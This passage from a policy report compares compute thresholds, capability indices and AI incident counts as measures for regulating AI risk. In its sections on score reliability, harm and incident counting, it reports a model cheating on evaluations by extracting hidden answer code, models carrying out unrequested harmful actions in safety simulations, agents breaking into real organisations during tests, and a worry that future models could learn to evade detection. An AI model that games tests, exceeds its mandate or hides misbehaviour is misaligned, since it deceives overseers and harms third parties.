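Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more critical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the thresholds in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the threshold in the US order, which suggested to her that officials cared more about what larger models might do one day than about the harm existing models were already doing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, other criteria alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting operations.

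Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some relevant problems but misunderstood what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them. The US order targeted future models and mainly required reporting, and the EU's presumption is open to challenge. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that if regulators dropped compute and relied on direct tests of danger, somebody would have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that plainly couldn't do what the evaluators were testing for.

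The reply answers much of Hooker's case. A filter that only decides which models to test can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Misses are more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. Her warning that the relation between compute and risk is changing is mostly about misses, and much of what has happened since 2024 supports it.

A group of experts convened at the request of California's governor came down between the two positions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that established methods exist for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it early, and that outsiders may be able to verify it. They then list five deficits:

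- Models for text, images and other media use vastly different amounts of compute.
- Algorithms improve so fast that thresholds may need very frequent updates.
- The number carries no information about how developers distribute a model or how many people adopt it.
- Developers are shifting compute from training models to running them.
- Training on the output of other models makes the total hard to define.

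They conclude that thresholds may work best as an initial filter, "if training compute thresholds are used at all". Heim and Koessler make essentially the same recommendation, but more enthusiastically.

### An operation buys more every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that once required 10²⁵ FLOP of training would require a sixteenth as much three years later, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

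The rate is hard to estimate. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject and no agreement about which measure of performance to use. The rate matters a good deal, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the number of Nvidia A100 chips that could do the training in a week at their rated speed.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | A100 chips for a one-week run |
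|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 53,000 |
| 2.5-fold (a doubling every nine months) | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3,300 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,950 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 240 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 13 |

At 3-fold, the run would already be smaller than the one that trained the larger Thomson model, which is itself far below the EU's threshold. At 16-fold, a university department could carry out the run. A tonne of CO2 adds about the same warming in any year, but one operation in 2026 might achieve as much as 16 operations did in 2023, or as much as 4,000.

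Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold every year to keep catching models of the same ability, which would bring in more and more small developers. Raising it would spare those developers but let more capable models through. Raising it can still make sense, for instance if models of a given size turn out to be harmless or if society's defences improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶.

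Another option is to convert between operations run with older and newer algorithms, much as climate negotiators converted methane into CO2. The result, which researchers call effective compute, is the amount of compute that would have produced the same performance without the improvements in algorithms. Suppose a new method matches GPT-4's average error with a quarter of the operations, but matches its score on a coding test with a tenth. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then counts as 4 × 10²⁵ by the first comparison and as 10²⁶, California's threshold, by the second.

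The choice of test matters here much as the choice of time horizon matters for methane, although different time horizons still add up the same physical quantity, unlike different tests. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because it is hard to measure and checking it may require access to developers' trade secrets.

### Compute spent after training

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, perhaps by reasoning through more steps or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for the effect:

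effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

He imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that receives 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four extra powers of ten. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the EU's legal threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

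The rule is very rough. The studies Ord cites put the multiplier between 0.5 and 1, so his example could fall anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Many techniques for using extra inference also stop helping beyond some point, and they work much better on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. These limits were already loosening when Ord wrote, as OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

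Inference compute also affects how much harm a model can do at once. If one of two equally capable models needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many tasks with it, and a criminal who stole it would need the extra compute every time he used it. If a regulator counted inference toward the threshold, the same model would be above it for a user with a large budget and below it for everyone else. Ord points out that this would mean regulating dangerous uses, which is harder than regulating dangerous models.

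Among OpenAI's models, training compute no longer tracks capability closely. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about three times its estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler describe, the increase would have been nearly thirtyfold. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, so an inspector who prioritized models by compute would probably have examined the weaker one first. Before GPT-5 existed, Transformer proposed a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people expected GPT-5 to use. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

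Some of the effort has gone into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute used at this stage. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training made sense when later stages used a negligible share of compute, but it would now leave the compute behind this progress out of the total.

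Distillation complicates the count further. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses it to train a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student can be nearly as capable with much less compute of its own. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 10²⁴ to write practice material, and the student then took 5 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 5 × 10²⁴ if only its own training counts, 6 × 10²⁴ if writing the practice material counts too, and 5.6 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training is also included. Only the last total exceeds the EU's threshold, but Fenwick notes that the EU could still classify such a student as high-impact using benchmarks and other indicators.

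Specialised biology models may need their own compute threshold, if a threshold suits them at all. Tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and the quality of their data matters much more. Researchers have not established good scaling laws for them. A threshold low enough to include these tools would also cover many other developers. In an attempt to address this, the revoked US order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, which treated an operation on biological data as a thousand times more worrying than an operation on text, though nobody had measured that ratio.

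### More models over the line

A filter is useful only if it leaves few enough models for regulators to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. In April 2025, there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% range 45 to 148).

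The projection is based on three assumptions: the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, developers spend 30% to 40% of it on training models they release, and they keep dividing that training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The resulting count includes models that nobody will offer in Europe and leaves out modified versions made by other companies, some of which EU rules may cover, so it is not a forecast of how many models the EU will regulate.

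Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of new models covered then stays steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year. But a model could fall out of scope because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself was no safer than before.

Any such count requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Meta and DeepSeek published figures for their open models, while the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates. The leading closed models of 2026 seem to have no public estimates. A regulator can demand the number from the developer, but independent researchers can't check whether compute still tracks capability in these models, where it matters most.

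### Trigger, ranking, cap and price

Regulators can still use compute for the first of the four jobs, triggering scrutiny. The figure is easy to obtain, most developers fall below the threshold, and a developer caught by mistake can make its case to the Commission. Regulators need to revise the threshold regularly and have another way to reach dangerous models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models on other grounds, including their test results and whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users.

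Training compute is a reliable way to rank models by capability only when the differences in compute are large and the models are of the same kind and period. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 was very likely more capable than one trained with 10²² FLOP that year. But ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by compute probably puts them in the wrong order, even though the same company released them within months of each other.

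A cap can add up the operations used to train different models, but the total doesn't track the danger they pose. Ten models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each use as much compute as one trained with 10²⁵. The ten may pose almost no risk if the worry is an ability that appears only in larger models, but they may be worse than the single model if the worry is fraud committed with cheap models that anyone can run. A government could still limit total compute to slow development, but the limit wouldn't correspond to any particular amount of risk.

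Training compute gives no basis for pricing harm. Suppose two companies carry out identical training runs, then one keeps its model in the laboratory and the other releases it to millions of people. Any charge based on training compute would be the same for both.

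## Would a capability score be a better unit than compute?

A capability score would correct one fault of training compute, which can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. GPT-4.5, for example, probably took more compute to train than GPT-5, which is more capable. A regulator choosing which models to inspect would generally do better with test results than with FLOP, if the results were available in time. But nobody can add capability scores into a total, and they leave out much of what determines whether a model does harm.

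### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be trivial by 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which puts them all on one scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If D is 2 and α is 4, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 88%, and one with a capability of 3 scores 98%.

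Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer adjusts them until the formula reproduces the known results as closely as possible. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The index used 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and models gain most by doing well on the harder ones.

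A single capability score fits models' benchmark results fairly well, with some exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This matters for safety because a narrow protein-design tool might be more worrying than a good general-purpose chatbot.

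### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes a score in hours, which makes it easier to picture, and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

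A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

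### Why two 80s don't make 160

The ECI has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

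Two models that score 80 each have the same total as a third that scores 160. Adding 50 to every score would fit the benchmark results equally well, but the pair would then total 260 and the third model would have 210. Tonnes don't have this problem, because zero tonnes means no gas.

Time horizons do have a zero, but they can't be added together either. Two models with eight-hour horizons could work on two eight-hour tasks at the same time, but that wouldn't give them an even chance of completing one sixteen-hour task. METR likewise treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

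Equal increases in a capability score need not be equal increases in anything else. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon and the ECI also give different sizes for the same improvement. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If a model went from 150 to 155 on the ECI, a charge proportional to the ECI would rise by about 3%, while a charge proportional to the time horizon would roughly double.

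Differences between ECI scores are more useful than the scores themselves. If the best models gain 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress has doubled on this scale, and changing the scale's zero point or the size of its units wouldn't alter that. Anthropic has a threshold based on the rate of progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

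In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and estimated that by October its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the measured speed-up was in the ECI, and a METR researcher thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold. Ho and colleagues had used simulated data to test a simpler method of detecting such changes. It usually detected a doubling within two to three months, but raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

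### How firm are the scores?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the horizon was about 11 hours. If it excluded those attempts, the horizon was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). If it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours.

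METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether a model can do honest work, but less sense for judging danger, because a model that breaks into the answer key has shown some of the skill people worry about.

Even without cheating, METR has too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Having so few hard tasks also makes the estimates depend more on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

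Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and reported two scores on the same day in September 2026: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models. A regulator worried about misuse would probably care more about the higher score, since criminals have no reason to use the weaker harness.

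Benchmarks also saturate, which means that models score so well that the results no longer show which model is more capable. Epoch AI finds that this usually happens within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

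The ECI handles saturation by adding harder benchmarks, but their placement on its scale is less reliable at first because few models do well on them. In November, METR added longer tasks to its own set, including some that called for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

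Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart or the ECI suggest. If he is right, a regulator who relied on these scores would overestimate what the models can do in a laboratory or an office. The error could be smaller for crimes such as hacking, where success is often easy to check.

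### Effective compute as a compromise

Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, is a compromise between the two approaches. Ho and colleagues provide a way to calculate it from capability scores:

C = k × log F + b

F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average estimate of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

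The result is very sensitive to k. On the study's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If the Llama figures also hold for OpenAI's models, matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's algorithms would take about 500 times GPT-4's compute (e^(1.05/0.168)). Using k from Llama 2 alone gives about 190 times, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives about 6,300. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about three times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.

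Effective compute is a capability score converted into FLOP, so it looks like something people could add up. Heim and Koessler point out that it can track risk only as well as the underlying score does. They also worry that people could mistake it for a complete measure of risk because it combines compute with capability. For now, they think it best suits companies deciding when to test a model under their own safety policies, though they hope an agreed basket of benchmarks could eventually make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

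### From ability to harm

The best argument for using a capability score is that capability is more closely related to harm than compute is. Heim and Koessler rate the correlation with risk as medium to high for capability tests and medium for training compute. Compute still has practical advantages, especially because developers can train a model to score well on particular benchmarks.

Regulators can get closer still by testing for specific dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attacker must exploit a series of weaknesses in order. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one range, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A general capability score could easily miss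 that difference.

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, but some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of their benchmarks were nearly saturated.

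Companies already make decisions using capability thresholds, including ones for cyber and biological ability. These thresholds don't require adding scores together, so the lack of a natural zero matters little. An approximate score may also be enough. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Still, passing a capability threshold doesn't show whether a model will do more harm than good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, because attackers and defenders use many of the same cyber skills.

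Researchers do not seem to have established how much observed harm rises with each extra point of capability. Epoch AI's study of Mythos comes fairly close, because it compares test scores with events outside the laboratory. After Anthropic gave companies Mythos Preview to secure their software, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May.

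People had found and reported these weaknesses, so a rise in dangerous ability first showed up largely as work by defenders. Some of the increase may be due to funding, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Sceptics add that the release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

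Capability scores also leave out willingness, or how readily a model does harm when it can. The technology site The Next Web reported that in AI Security Institute simulations with safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a harmful action nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap could come from Astra's greater ability. But Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen in its comparable tests, although METR did not think Sol's software and research abilities were significantly beyond those of other leading models. So willingness can vary separately from ability, and a model prone to one kind of bad behaviour may be less prone to another.

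Regulators could also try to score willingness, but a falling score would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

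## Could recorded incidents and losses be counted instead?

Counting harm that has already happened would spare regulators from guessing how much harm a given amount of compute or capability will cause. Counts of deaths and dollars lost can also be summed, unlike capability scores. But nobody has anything close to a full record of the harm AI has done.

### What the main counts collect

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, review submissions from the public and specialists. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. They ask editors whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The harm can be modest, such as a court filing with AI-generated errors that a law firm later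 corrected, but routine downtime doesn't qualify. Editors record allegations without investigating whether each one is true.

The database groups articles about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports of them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses news reports to count AI incidents and hazards automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which did harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else. Another model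 merges events that look like duplicates. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and 30.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* also presents a standard form for reporting incidents. The OECD started with 88 possible questions and cut them to 29. Seven are mandatory, including those on the type of harm and its severity. If governments adopt the form, their records will at least have the same fields.

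According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AIID by cause, type of harm and severity. Because its incidents come from the AIID, it isn't an independent third count.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the latest totals. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 it recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD's monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The OECD therefore counts nearly as many incidents in an average month as the AIID's editors recorded in all of 2025.

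### What a rising total can mean

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Suppose that use doubled, harm per use fell by 40%, and the share of harms that reached the database rose by 30%. The count would rise by 56% (2 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.56), almost exactly the AIID's increase for 2025. It would rise by about as much if harm per use increased by 55% and nothing else changed.

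Press attention can raise or lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes how reports increase when AI is in the news, and how each incident may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD seems aware of this, since its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* presents trends in each topic's share of media coverage.

Changes in method also affect the counts. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to large language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier events. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event is likely to be recorded as a separate one. The AIID, by contrast, undercounts recent events. Abraham and colleagues found that its records of self-driving car incidents arrived an average of 170 days late. Stanford HAI notes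 that editors keep revising totals for past years, so the 2025 figure will probably grow.

A survey that doesn't depend on journalists shows a more mixed trend. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

News-based counts also miss whole kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. Most of the study's sources were in English, and none contained a child's own account.

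A rate also needs a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Aviation uses passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report their collisions, and it publishes the miles they drive, but most other uses of AI have no such figures. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight popular pieces of software. Stars show how many programmers took an interest in the software, which may have little to do with how many fake videos criminals made with it.

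### A count that rose while the rate fell

Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support. They searched both databases for such cases, then estimated the true totals from other sources.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
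|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

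Total harm rose by an estimated two-thirds or so, while the estimated chance of a harmful response in any one conversation nearly halved. Someone who saw only the OECD entries would conclude that the problem had become almost ten times worse. The AIID's 12 incidents also vary widely in how many people they cover. Some describe one person's death or injury, while one is based on an OpenAI statement about its users as a whole. Together, the 12 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

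The estimates start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to all US chatbot users. They then estimated from OpenAI's test results that models responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025 and 8% of the time by the end of that year. Those tests used difficult conversations, so the real level of harm could be much lower. The direction of change is more reliable than the level, though still uncertain. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they estimated a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

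Yearly totals can hide a decline that begins partway through the year. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 people a week received harmful responses in January 2024, out of 34 million weekly users. In December 2025 the figure was about 29,000, out of 243 million. The yearly total still rose in 2025 because use had grown for months before the models improved.

This was one of the easier cases, because a company had published usage figures. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could not determine the trend. Attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and victims seldom report attacks that fail.

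### One break-in or 700 agents

Even a regulator with perfect information would have to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

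The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra make a useful third case, because nobody outside the test came to any harm.

| Unit | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's disclosure | Institute's simulation | Which looks worst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes made public | 1 | 1 | 1 | A tie |
| Real organisations entered | 1 | 3 | 0 | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Agents that took part | About 700 | At least 3 | No figure | Hugging Face attack |
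| Share of runs with an unrequested attack | No figure | No figure | 29.2% | Only the simulation has a rate |

Anthropic's 15 affected systems can't be compared with the 700 agents, because the systems were victims' machines and the agents were attackers. The number of agents is also a poor unit, since it depends on how many copies of a model OpenAI chose to run. A tenth as many agents might have done the same damage.

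The AIID's rules limit how these cases can be counted, but don't always give a single number. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat a coordinated operation as one incident, but usually to separate events with different victims or dates. They also allow records of both a whole campaign and its parts, if each record is useful on its own. The attack on Hugging Face would most naturally count as one incident. Anthropic's disclosure could count as one, three or four. The simulation is the only one of the three cases with a known rate, but it normally wouldn't count as an incident because editors exclude failures that stay within testing.

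Better rules would help, but probably only up to a point. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and some uncertainty is unavoidable.

### Weighting incidents by severity

One remedy is to give worse incidents more weight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* currently uses a language model to rate each incident in 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial and psychological. Each rating is one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

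The levels rank incidents by severity but don't show how much worse one level is than another. If one year has ten incidents at the second level and another has two at the fifth, scoring the levels from 1 to 5 points gives totals of 20 for the first year and 10 for the second. If each level is instead ten times as bad as the one below it (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points), the totals are 100 and 20,000. Someone has to judge how many small harms equal a large one, and set the weights accordingly, before the total means anything.

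Ratings can also be wrong. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes an earlier version of the tool, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. If each point is a tenfold step, a two-point error changes an incident's weight by a factor of 100. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, it has not yet published the supporting article, and its introductory page still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

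Mylius did not claim that a given level in one category is as bad as the same level in another, so the scale cannot be used to compare a serious financial loss with a serious injury. It also excludes harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time.

Financial losses avoid some of these difficulties. A loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million, and insurers and courts have experience in checking such figures. But many of the worst harms have no dollar figure, and the first figures made public are often claims in lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cautions that a harm alleged under a legal theory may not have occurred.

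### Will legal duties produce better data?

Companies know far more than journalists do, so a duty to report could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office, but the businesses that use those models don't have to. Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

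California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires a handful of frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which are catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires public disclosure. They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

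These laws may well help officials investigate particular failures, but they are unlikely to produce comparable statistics. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice might not appear in the European or Californian figures at all. A theft of model weights could appear in both, and an outsider would have no way to tell that it was the same event. The EU also requires many providers to monitor their systems after release. This could yield figures on use, but the EU doesn't specify how providers should analyse the data.

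*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats a reporting system's purpose as one of its basic design choices.

The 2025 paper also separates reporting systems run by regulators from those run by agencies with no power to punish. A company that fears a fine has a reason to report as little as the law allows, so a low count could result from minimal reporting as easily as from safe models.

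### What the oil industry learned at Texas City

Specialists in process safety, the field that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, have faced the same choice of what to measure. They distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries and spills, from leading indicators, such as overdue inspections or broken alarms.

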